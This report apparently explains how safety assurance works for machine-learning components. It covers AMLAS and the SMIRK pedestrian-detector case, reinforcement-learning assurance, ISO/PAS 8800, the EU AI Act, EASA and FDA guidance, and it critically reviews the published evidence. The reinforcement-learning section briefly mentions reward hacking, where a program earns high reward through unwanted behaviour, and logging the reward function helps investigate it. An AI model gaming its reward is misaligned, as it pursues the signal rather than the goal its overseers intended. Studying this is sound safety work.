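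The anomaly detector also rejected some pedestrians, which raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The overall miss rate of 3.2% is within the 7% limit, but the verification data contains only three human figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. In the published results for each group, the worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The simulator put each figure through the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres should show the worker. SMIRK therefore missed him in nearly 9% of them, which is above the limit. The figures in the training data wear casual or business clothes, which may be why the anomaly detector rejected him so often.

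Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group and conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, including one to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. The figures for the worker make that conclusion doubtful. A wrong rejection is also more serious than a miss in a single image, because SMIRK keeps ignoring any object it has rejected.

Another requirement is looser in the test report than in the specification. The specification allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the test report allows 3%. SMIRK's result was 2.3%, which meets only the test report's limit.

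The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time, but two scenarios ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which hit her at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. Both count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid the collision. In 13 further scenarios with shapes instead of pedestrians, the car never braked.

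One link in the GSN argument is also weak. The claim that SMIRK rejects unfamiliar input is supported by the design of the anomaly detector, which does not show that the detector works. The test results that would show this appear under a different claim.

The evidence on ghost braking is therefore good but narrow. It covers a few plain shapes in a simulator, although Borg and colleagues mention animals as a possible cause. They acknowledge that the simulator offers little variety in non-pedestrian objects, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their openness lets readers find these problems, which a safety case that reported only overall rates would hide.

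### Starting from requirements or from known weaknesses

With AMLAS, the team starts from what the product must do and works down from there. They don't assume any particular weakness in the AI, although the data properties prompt them to look for some. With concern-based mapping, the method used in the driverless train study, the team starts from a list of known AI hazards and derives requirements from each.

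The AMLAS approach can miss anything that the hazard analysis overlooks. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had used AMLAS. Once the tool was in use, it emerged that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the developers had not identified during design. The approach can also miss a weakness that no requirement covers. SMIRK's team had requirements for false positives and for misses, but none for how often the anomaly detector may reject an unfamiliar-looking person. A list of AI hazards with entries for data representation and robustness might have prompted the team to check this rejection rate for each figure.

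Concern-based mapping can miss problems that start outside the AI. In SMIRK's two collisions, the network recognised the pedestrian immediately, so better data or a more robust model would not have helped. The car might have needed a lower speed or an earlier trigger. A list of AI hazards also does not show how much each one matters to the product, because that depends on the system safety requirements.

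One assurance case can use both methods if AMLAS supplies the main argument and the team uses the hazard list to challenge it. For each claim, the team looks for AI hazards that could make it false, and for each hazard, it looks for the claim that deals with it. The table shows how this could work for SMIRK, with pairings inferred from the two methods:

| AI hazard | AMLAS claim it threatens | Situation in SMIRK |
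|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | The component is safe in the defined environment (stage 1) | The ODD is small and detailed |
| Incorrect data labels | The data is accurate (stage 3) | The simulator generates the labels, and the team checked a sample |
| Problems of synthetic data | The data is relevant (stage 3) | All images are synthetic, so the claim holds only in the simulator |
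| Insufficient data representation | The data is complete (stage 3) | Three human figures for training, none in work clothes |
| Inappropriate data splitting | Verification is independent of development (stage 5) | Each dataset has its own figures and shapes |
| Lack of robustness | The model meets its robustness requirements (stage 5) | Results differ greatly between figures |

A hazard without a matching claim leaves a gap in the argument. For example, SMIRK's team excluded deliberate attacks because the standard it followed, ISO 21448, does not cover them. In a combined case, the team would have to record and justify that exclusion.

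### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, so there is no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt AMLAS to this case as AMLAS-RL. They keep the six stages but make several changes:

- The requirements for the model largely overlap with those for the system, because the program controls the system's behaviour. A single action is hard to call safe or unsafe, so the requirements apply to whole sequences.
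- In the data stage, the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, where ordinary AMLAS has three datasets. The four data properties still apply. For example, a simulator should reproduce the real dynamics (accurate) and cover the operating environment (complete).
- The development log includes the reward function. This helps the team investigate reward hacking, in which the program earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted.
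- The log of erroneous behaviour records sequences of events, because the cause of a crash may lie many steps earlier.

Their case study is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It must succeed in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. After the vehicle passed its internal test, the verification team ran 500 random trials and another 250 with the vehicle starting close to the obstacle. The team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 trials and used it to calculate the same quantities.

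| Result | Requirement | Internal test | Random trials | Starts near obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle fails two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3 to revise the plans. The case study therefore ends without a finished safety case. All the other results looked acceptable, which shows why a verification team should design its own tests.

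Even those results are weaker evidence than they appear. The limit of 20 timesteps applies to every mission, but the tests compare it with an average, and many missions could exceed 20 when the average is 15.5. The measured success rates are also too close to 60% to show whether the true rates are above it. With 1,000 internal trials, a measured rate of 60.2% is consistent with a true rate between about 57% and 63%.

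The published formulas also contain errors. As printed, the reward function subtracts a negative penalty, so hitting the obstacle would increase the reward. The formal properties also mix up the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal. These are probably misprints, since the vehicle reached its goal in 60% of trials, which would be unlikely if it had been rewarded for collisions. In a real assurance case, such formulas would be part of the evidence, so a reviewer should find these errors.

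### Assurance 2.0 and the criticism of AMLAS

Assurance 2.0, a framework by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, offers a different way to build a case. It restricts each step of the argument to one of five types, or building blocks. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe them as follows (the examples are added here):

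| Building block | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes an abstract claim specific | From "SMIRK rarely brakes without reason" to a limit of 0.1% |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | From the model on the developers' computer to the model in the car |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into simpler ones | One claim for each weather condition |
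| Calculation | Supports a claim with quantitative reasoning | A system's failure rate from those of its sensors |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | A claim about labels and the audit report |

Side claims justify the steps of the argument, and the case also records defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. A side claim would expose the weak step in SMIRK's argument, because the team would have to justify treating a description of the anomaly detector as evidence that it works. GSN also allows such justifications but gives teams more freedom to omit them.

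The framework does not specify which claims a team needs, so Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, propose a grid for identifying them. They divide a vehicle's life into requirements engineering, verification and validation, and the time after deployment. These phases contain 15 steps taken from industry standards. For each step, the team considers six factors borrowed from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This gives 90 combinations. For the step of running tests, for instance, the team would need claims about the testers, their tools and the test data.

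Chen and colleagues present the grid as a way to make a safety case complete. The grid should make topics harder to forget, but a team can fill every cell and still overlook a specific weakness. For example, "Materials" includes the training data, but the word wouldn't prompt an engineer to check whether any of the people in the images wear work clothes. The list of AI hazards is more useful for finding weaknesses like this.

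Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS because the evidence takes a lot of effort to produce, the process is largely manual with little tool support, and it concentrates on development. SMIRK supports the point about effort, since Borg and colleagues found that even their minimal ODD led to a large safety case. Chen and colleagues propose spreadsheet templates from which software can draw the diagrams. This would save time, especially after changes, but most of SMIRK's problems were with the evidence rather than the diagrams.

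Paterson and colleagues largely accept the point about tools, which they list as future work. As for the focus on development, their revised deployment stage includes monitoring during operation, and they plan to extend AMLAS to continuous assurance.

Chen and colleagues also criticise a different machine learning framework, by Dong and colleagues, for its poor links to the safety case for the whole system. AMLAS does have such a link, because its top claim refers to requirements from the system's hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues accept that this is not enough for a complete case, and recommend combining AMLAS with ISO 21448 or with SACE, York's own guidance for whole autonomous systems. Borg and colleagues combined AMLAS with ISO 21448 and found the two compatible. They used ISO 21448 for the system perspective and AMLAS to organise the evidence for machine learning.

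The York researchers also do not yet know how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements within AMLAS, or how to justify its four data properties from a safety perspective. A team can therefore complete every pattern and still need its own arguments for choosing an mAP of 0.90 or three human figures for training.

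## What do standards and laws ask for at each stage?

AMLAS and the hazard table from the train study are voluntary. A developer's obligations depend on the product and where the company sells it. Carmakers follow industry standards that customers expect, a company selling recruitment software in Europe has to prepare for the EU AI Act, and aircraft and medical devices have their own regulators. These standards and laws cover much the same lifecycle stages, but they protect against different harms and accept different kinds of evidence.

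### Road vehicles

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less consensus than a full standard, and companies adopt it voluntarily. It supplements ISO 26262 (functional safety) and ISO 21448 (SOTIF). Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain how the three divide the work:

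| Part of the product | Applicable text |
|---|---|
| The vehicle function as a whole | ISO 26262 |
| Every part that contains no AI | ISO 26262 |
| Conventional software that prepares a model's input or processes its output | ISO 26262 |
| The AI system as a whole, and the trained model in it | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Performance limits of functions with complex sensors, such as cameras or lidar | ISO 21448, in addition |

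ISO 26262 covers some parts of an AI system and ISO/PAS 8800 covers others. Suppose conventional code shrinks camera images before they reach the model. If the code crashes, ISO 26262 applies. If the code works as specified but removes detail the model needs to recognise a distant child, the team will notice the problem only by examining the code and the model together.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, summarise the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800. The authors work for the chipmaker Qualcomm. In outline, a team does the following:

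1. It starts an assurance argument and derives safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle function.
2. It specifies, collects and checks the data.
3. It designs and trains the model.
4. It verifies that the AI system meets its requirements, then validates it as part of the larger system.
5. It monitors the system in operation. If it modifies the system, someone has to approve it again before it returns to the road.

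The team analyses safety alongside these steps and can use established techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes.

According to Skoglund and colleagues, a team has to go back and change the requirements or the system around the model if it finds that suitable data is too scarce, that the model performs poorly in new conditions, or that the evidence is too weak to show compliance. For example, the team might restrict where the function operates or add a different kind of sensor.

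### From triggering condition to AI error

ISO 21448 calls the circumstances that expose a functional insufficiency "triggering conditions". Under these conditions, the model can produce an AI error, which may violate a safety requirement.

Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. An AI module decides whether the car is on one. Their analysis traces a collision back to a learning problem in this module, which gives the following chain:

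| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to one |
| Functional insufficiency | The model has not learned to tell the two roads apart |
| AI error | The module reports that the car is on the motorway |
| Effect on the vehicle | The car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts |
| Hazardous event | The car follows a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something |

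Developers could address the insufficiency in the chain by collecting training data from roads beside motorways, the error by comparing the result with a second source such as a map, or the triggering condition by withholding the feature near such roads.

The standards also lead to different results for this example. Under ISO 26262, Abbaspour and colleagues put unintended activation in the second-highest class for severity, the second-lowest for exposure and the second-highest for difficulty of control. This gives a rating of "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. Under ISO 21448, whose first check does not consider exposure, the same severity and controllability mean the team has to assess the remaining risk.

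Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that a QM rating is no reason to exempt an AI component from safety work. Their own rating supports this, because if they had rated exposure one class higher, the table in ISO 26262 would have given ASIL A, the lowest safety-relevant level.

They then derive nine requirements for the module, as a proof of concept. These six show where such requirements can come from:

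| Origin | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1% with GPS errors of up to 5 metres, moderate camera noise, and light to moderate weather |
| Reliability | At least 99% of classifications are correct, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Fairness | Accuracy varies by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads |
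| Safety analysis | If the module's confidence falls below 0.80, the car requests a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which alerts the driver and slows the car |
| Known insufficiencies | The module checks the camera calibration and GPS accuracy every ten minutes |
| Measures outside the vehicle | The module updates its map at least every 24 hours |

All of these are specific enough to check, but a careful review would reject some of them. The module must produce at least five confidence scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 false classifications in that time, but the other half of the same requirement allows only one. Under another of the nine requirements, the car must slow to 10 km/h or less if its estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds. On a motorway, that could cause the kind of collision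 the requirements are meant to prevent.

The last step is to test whether the requirements achieve their purpose. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest comparing the measured risk with a target, such as one unwanted event per million kilometres, and tightening the requirements if the risk is too high. By the usual formula, a team would need about 3 million kilometres without such an event to show with 95% confidence that the car meets this target. If the team tightens the requirements by, for example, raising the confidence limit from 0.80 to 0.85, the car will hand control back to the driver more often, sometimes unnecessarily.

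### Tracing requirements to the data

ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate lifecycle for datasets, covering requirements, design, implementation, safety analysis, verification, validation and maintenance. It also calls for a two-way link between each AI safety requirement and its dataset requirements.

The fairness requirement in the table could lead to a requirement for a minimum number of recordings from wet rural roads. The team can follow the link forward to check that every safety requirement has data to support it, and backward to see which safety requirements are affected when the data changes. If the team discovers that its wet rural recordings have bad labels, it can look up which safety requirements it has to check again.

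Requirements from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 reach the dataset only through the AI safety requirements. This keeps tracing simple, but it makes the AI safety requirements a single point of failure. If they omit motorway-like roads, the data team will have no requirement to collect data from them.

### A battery-charge estimator

Skoglund and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE, applied ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262 to a component that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. The car needs an estimate because it cannot measure the charge directly. Conventional software adds up the current flowing in and out, and combines this with the battery's voltage at rest and a physical model. A neural network can instead learn to estimate the charge from voltage, current and temperature.

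The dangerous error is underestimating the battery's charge. If a nearly full battery registers as half empty, the car may overcharge it. The battery can then overheat and, in the worst case, enter thermal runaway, in which rising heat generates more heat. Skoglund and colleagues name gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment as the most severe hazard.

Their design uses a common pattern in which a simple monitor, also called a safety cage, supervises a complex component. The network produces the estimate, while a conventional program monitors voltage and temperature and blocks the estimate if it could lead to thermal runaway. This lets engineers assign the strictest safety requirements to the simple part, which they know how to build and verify under ISO 26262.

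This works fully only if the monitor can intervene in every way that the network can fail. Otherwise the network keeps some safety requirements of its own. To find out which, Skoglund and colleagues treated the estimator as a sensor, because ISO 26262 already lists how sensors fail. Readings can leave the valid range, be off by a constant amount, stay stuck at a plausible value, or oscillate. They went through the standard's safety measures for sensors and assigned each to the monitor or the network. Three concerns remained with the network:

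| AI-specific concern | Failures to cover |
|---|---|
| Detecting abnormal behaviour of the model during operation | Stuck values, oscillation |
| Detecting constant errors by feeding the model test patterns with known answers | Stuck values, constant offsets |
| Responding properly to invalid sensor input | Values outside the valid range |

Two further questions for an assessor are whether the data was good and representative enough to begin with, and whether it remains valid as the car is used in new conditions. The failures on the list are the conventional ones for any sensor, but their causes can be AI hazards such as poor training data.

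The monitor reads the same kinds of signal as the network, a weakness the study does not examine. If both rely on one faulty voltage sensor, the network may give a wrong estimate when the monitor is least able to detect it.

### What the fault injection found

Skoglund and colleagues gathered evidence on the network's robustness by deliberately corrupting its input, a technique called fault injection. They used an existing network, trained on public battery data, that estimates a battery's charge from 300 successive measurements of voltage, current and temperature, each scaled between 0 and 1.

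Each of these numbers has 64 bits. In each experiment, the researchers fixed a single bit of one input at 0 or at 1 from the start of a discharge cycle. They did this for bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, which makes 372 combinations. They compared the network's estimates with its estimates from the uncorrupted data.

Some faults had no effect because the bit already had the value the researchers fixed it at. Others changed the estimates considerably. Voltage errors had the largest effect, followed by errors in current and then temperature. The effect also depended on the state of the battery. One voltage bit, when stuck at 1, mattered only once the charge had fallen below about 44%.

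This happens because bits 2 to 12 of the stored number hold the exponent, which sets the number's order of magnitude. With a particular exponent bit stuck at 1, a scaled voltage of 0.8 stays the same, but a voltage of 0.4 becomes 1.6. The fault has no effect until the voltage drops, so a test on a full battery would miss it.

The temperature results were less predictable. Faults that fixed a bit at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, yet the faults in the temperature data affected the estimates least. The network's estimates evidently depend little on temperature, which cannot be determined from the input data alone.

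Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor has to detect such faults. The arithmetic suggests that some are much easier to detect than others. If a scaled value is at least 0.25, any exponent bit that changes to 1 in these experiments pushes the value above 1, so a simple range check would catch it. An exponent bit that changes to 0 makes the value smaller, so it stays between 0 and 1 and passes the same check. To detect those faults, the monitor would have to compare the sensors with each other or with earlier readings.

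As evidence for a safety case, the experiments have several limits:

- They measure the size of the error but not its direction, although only estimates that are too low lead to the most severe hazard.
- They have no acceptance threshold, so no result counts as a pass or a failure.
- The data covers discharging at room temperature, while overcharging happens during charging. The researchers argue that a low estimate at the end of a discharge is still dangerous when charging begins.
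- A single stuck bit differs from a sensor whose whole reading has frozen, because the corrupted value continues to change.
- Nobody tested the monitor, which the researchers leave to future work.

The study is most useful for showing how to divide responsibilities. An assessor can see which failures the monitor should handle, which are left to the network, and which still lack evidence.

### Other industrial products

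Outside the car industry, functional safety work usually starts from IEC 61508. The matching document for AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it describes methods but contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but additional methods can compensate. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. The report also classifies uses by how they affect safety, from AI that is part of a safety function to AI that cannot affect one. A neural network might therefore be acceptable inside a safety cage but not on its own.

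A successor with the same title, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can set requirements.

### When the EU AI Act applies, and to what

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those rules cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also require providers to have a quality management system and a plan for monitoring after release.

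In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules through an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. The law gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for easing compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates:

- From 2 December 2027, the rules apply to the uses named in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement.
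- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that already have EU safety legislation, which Annex I lists.

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. Products in Section A, such as medical devices, have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, such as cars and trains, and the substantive requirements have to come from each sector's own legislation. The Act therefore does not directly impose its robustness requirement on the driverless train or the battery estimator. The power-grid tool is treated differently because Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity.

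The amending law also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. To avoid a gap, the Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

The same law clarified that a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify, unless its failure would be dangerous. A charge estimator would therefore qualify if a wrong estimate could set the battery on fire, even if the manufacturer calls it a "range optimisation feature".

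### From legal requirement to verification activity

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't specify a test. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* with a table that maps legal requirements to concrete checks.

They group the Act's obligations under eleven requirements. Seven come from an EU expert group's earlier principles for trustworthy AI: human oversight, robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal well-being, and accountability. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation, and record-keeping. The eleven break down into 48 smaller requirements with 66 verification activities, taken from standards, data protection law, an auditing manual, and research papers.

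Each activity has two labels, type and target. The type is either a control, which checks how an organisation works, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. The target is the data, the model, the processes or the final product. An auditor can use these labels to list, for example, every test of the data.

Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests, five of them for robustness. Nine activities concern the model, and only one of those, a check of whether its confidence scores are accurate, concerns the model alone. A provider could therefore complete most of the table without running the system. The emphasis on controls partly reflects the law, which regulates organisations as well as products, but it makes the table a poor substitute for a safety case.

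The robustness requirement shows how the mapping works, and where it stops:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Law | Article 15 |
| Requirement | Technical robustness and safety |
| Smaller requirement | Resilience and reliability |
| Verification activity | Drift detection: confirm that mechanisms monitor changes in the data, and evaluate the system's behaviour under such changes |
| Labels | Test; data and processes |
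| Source of the method | A manual for AI auditors from ISACA, an association of IT auditors |

The result is more concrete than Article 15, but it is not yet a verifiable requirement because it has no metric, threshold or time limit. A monitor that raises the alarm after six months could pass. Part of the activity also requires only that a mechanism exist, which an auditor can confirm from a document. A team would have to add something like "the monitor raises an alarm within one day when the distance between new data and training data exceeds ε". The auditor could then replay altered data and check whether the alarm goes off.

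### The Scania case study

Buscemi and colleagues illustrate their mapping with a system from the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania. It monitors the network that connects a vehicle's electronic components and uses machine learning to detect cyberattacks.

The case study is more specific about drift detection. Updating a component or its firmware can change the messages on the network, so the system should detect when the data departs from its usual distribution and trigger retraining or a review. This is a sensible reading of the requirement, since a harmless update could otherwise look like an attack.

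The entries describe both finished work and plans. The team tested early models under heavy simulated traffic and tried artificial attacks, including manipulated timing messages. Drift detection and the fallback to simpler rules appear only as instructions to "monitor" and "ensure". The case study reports no detection rates, thresholds or failed checks. It shows that the mapping can organise work on a real product, but not whether the product would comply.

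The case study also omits some activities without giving a reason. It leaves out deliberate fault injection in realistic conditions, which the mapping lists under robustness, although the battery experiments show how much such tests can reveal. The numbering is also inconsistent, with M4.4 referring to dataset descriptions in the mapping but model descriptions in the case study. Such errors are easy to correct in a paper, but in a compliance file they could lead an auditor to the wrong evidence.

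The legal classification is also open to question. The case study classifies the system as high-risk on the grounds that it is a safety component and has a role in critical infrastructure. If the Act covers it only as a component of a road vehicle, it falls under Section B, and Article 15 does not apply directly. The mapping also deliberately excludes sector standards such as ISO 26262, which Scania's engineers would normally use.

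Buscemi and colleagues describe their mapping as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. It works best as a checklist of obligations. Because it starts from the law, it has no column for hazards, so a team cannot use it to identify which of the 66 activities matter most for a particular product.

### The missing European standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act lacks. If a provider follows one, authorities assume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements, which is called a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

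The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and adopted an exceptional measure to speed up their work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft skips the formal vote if it receives a positive response in the enquiry, when national members comment on it. The committee then addresses the comments in the next version, so a provider could be following a standard with weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

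| Subject | Standard | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026; harmonised since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, sent out for enquiry in May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
| Transparency; human oversight | prEN 18229-2; prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Quality of datasets; bias | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 | In development |
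| Accuracy of computer vision; cybersecurity | prEN 18281; prEN 18282 | In development |

EN 18286 is so far the only harmonised standard for the EU AI Act. It helps providers comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. A company that follows it can presume that its testing procedures are adequate, but not that its product performs well, for example that a detector works in fog. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect to October.

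The logging standard's publication date, given in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, leaves about six months before the rules for Annex III systems apply, and the Commission's review has to fit into that time. Until more standards are available, a mapping such as the one by Buscemi and colleagues can help providers prepare, but it carries no presumption of conformity.

### Aviation

The AI Act indirectly influences the aviation law under which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation now require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it makes rules about AI safety components. Aircraft manufacturers have no new requirements to meet from this change until the Commission makes those rules.

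EASA's most detailed guidance is a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from March 2024. It covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It sets objectives for each stage:

- **Scoping:** The applicant describes the intended use and the operational design domain (ODD), and assesses the safety of the whole system.
- **Data:** The applicant sets requirements for the data and checks that it is complete and representative.
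- **Modelling:** The applicant plans and documents the training, then verifies the trained model on separate data.
- **Deployment:** The applicant converts the model for the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again there.
- **Operation:** The applicant records data and continues to assess safety.

EASA draws this process as a W instead of the V used for conventional development. The extra strokes represent the work on data and training. The repeated verification on the target hardware resembles the deployment stage of AMLAS.

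The concept paper is not binding. In November 2025 EASA moved towards formal rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI, acceptable means of compliance and guidance. Even when final, acceptable means of compliance are not compulsory in EU aviation, because applicants may show that another method meets the same rule.

### Medical devices

In the United States, many medical devices need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale. This requirement and the rules for manufacturers' quality management are legally binding. FDA guidance, draft or final, contains recommendations.

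The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends what a manufacturer should submit, and the items can be arranged by stage:

- **Scoping:** a description of the device, its users and its intended use, with a risk assessment that includes misunderstandings by users
- **Data:** where the data came from, how people labelled it, how well it represents the intended patients, and how the manufacturer kept test data separate
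- **Modelling:** how the model works and how the manufacturer trained it
- **Evaluation:** performance results, including results for relevant groups of patients
- **Operation:** a plan for monitoring performance

Results by patient group could reveal the kind of weakness that was not visible in SMIRK's overall miss rate. In December 2024, the FDA also issued final guidance on plans for future changes to a model. Manufacturers can have these plans approved in advance.

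A company that sells the same device in Europe must meet EU medical device law and, from August 2028, the AI Act. The amending law allows the Commission to limit individual requirements of the Act where product legislation already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so manufacturers do not yet know how much work they will have to do twice.

### The regimes side by side

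| | ISO/PAS 8800 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EASA concept paper | FDA draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | AI safety requirements, derived from those of the vehicle function | Intended purpose; risk management | Intended use, ODD, safety assessment | Intended use, users, risk assessment |
| Data | Dataset requirements with links to safety requirements | Relevant and representative data, as free of errors as possible | Complete and representative data | Sources, labels, representation of patients |
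| Modelling | Design and training, with safety analysis | Documented design | Planned and verified training | Description of the model and its training |
| Evaluation and deployment | Verification of the AI system; validation in the larger system | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity; conformity assessment | Verification after training and on the target hardware | Performance, including by patient group |
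| Monitoring | Monitoring; new approval after changes | Logs, monitoring, incident reports | Data recording, continued safety assessment | Monitoring plan |
| Harm covered | Injury | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Mainly accidents; also security and ethical concerns | Harm to patients and users, including from ineffective devices |
| Who assesses | The manufacturer, often with an independent assessor | The provider or a notified body | EASA | The FDA |
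| Explicit safety argument | Yes | No | No | No |
| Status | Voluntary specification | Binding law, applicable from December 2027 and August 2028 | Guidance | Draft guidance |

Which AI hazards belong in the mapping depends on the kinds of harm each standard or law covers. A program that ranks job applicants unfairly violates fundamental rights and can breach the AI Act, but it doesn't injure anyone, so the reasoning in ISO/PAS 8800 does not apply to it. A pedestrian detector that misses children is a safety problem under any of these standards and laws, whether or not it is also considered discrimination.

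The AI Act has two assessment procedures, an internal check by the provider and an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require a notified body. The provider of the power-grid tool would therefore assess it internally, without independent review. EASA and the FDA, by contrast, examine the evidence themselves before they authorise a product.

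ISO/PAS 8800 is the only one of the four that makes an assurance argument part of the process. The AI Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, but not an explanation of why the documents together show that the system is safe. EASA expects applicants to show how they meet each objective, and the FDA draft lists what to submit. A manufacturer can still add an argument, and Adler and Klaes's objection that checklists leave the reasoning implicit is a good reason to do so.

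Teams can use much of their evidence to meet several standards and laws, though each requires it for a different purpose. A label audit for a medical scanner could go into the data section of an FDA submission and the data governance file for the AI Act. If the audit were for a car, ISO/PAS 8800 would also require the team to trace it to a particular safety requirement, and so to decide how many wrong labels are acceptable under that requirement.

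## How can an assessor tell whether the evidence supports the claim?

Whichever standard or law applies, someone eventually has to read the evidence and decide whether it supports the safety claim. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe the four-step review in the standard for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN):

1. The reviewer identifies the claims, the evidence and the links between them.
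2. The reviewer checks the structure, looking for circular arguments, claims without support and evidence with no clear role.
3. The reviewer checks that the argument is complete and unambiguous, including the documents it refers to.
4. The reviewer challenges the argument by asking whether its premises are enough to establish its conclusion.

Each step takes more effort and knowledge of the product than the one before. In much of the second step, the assessor looks for missing links, which works the same way in a hazard table.

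### Tracing in both directions

The table shows an invented mapping for the track detector of a driverless train, with two deliberate faults.

| Row | AI hazard | Verifiable requirement | Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong labels | At most 2% of the reviewed labels are wrong | Label audit report | The labels are accurate enough |
| 2 | Lack of robustness | The detector scores at least 0.85 in fog | Fog test report | The detector is reliable in fog |
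| 3 | Data drift | A monitor raises an alarm within a day if the images change | | The team will notice changes along the line |
| 4 | Inappropriate data splitting | No stretch of line is in both the training and test data | Data log | The test scores are trustworthy |
| 5 | | | Speed test report | |

To trace forward, the assessor starts with each hazard and looks for a result. Row 3 has a requirement but no evidence. The monitor may work, but without a recorded test the claim has no support. If the team plans to run the test later, it can mark the claim as "undeveloped" in GSN with a hollow diamond. This is honest about the gap, but the assessor still cannot accept the claim.

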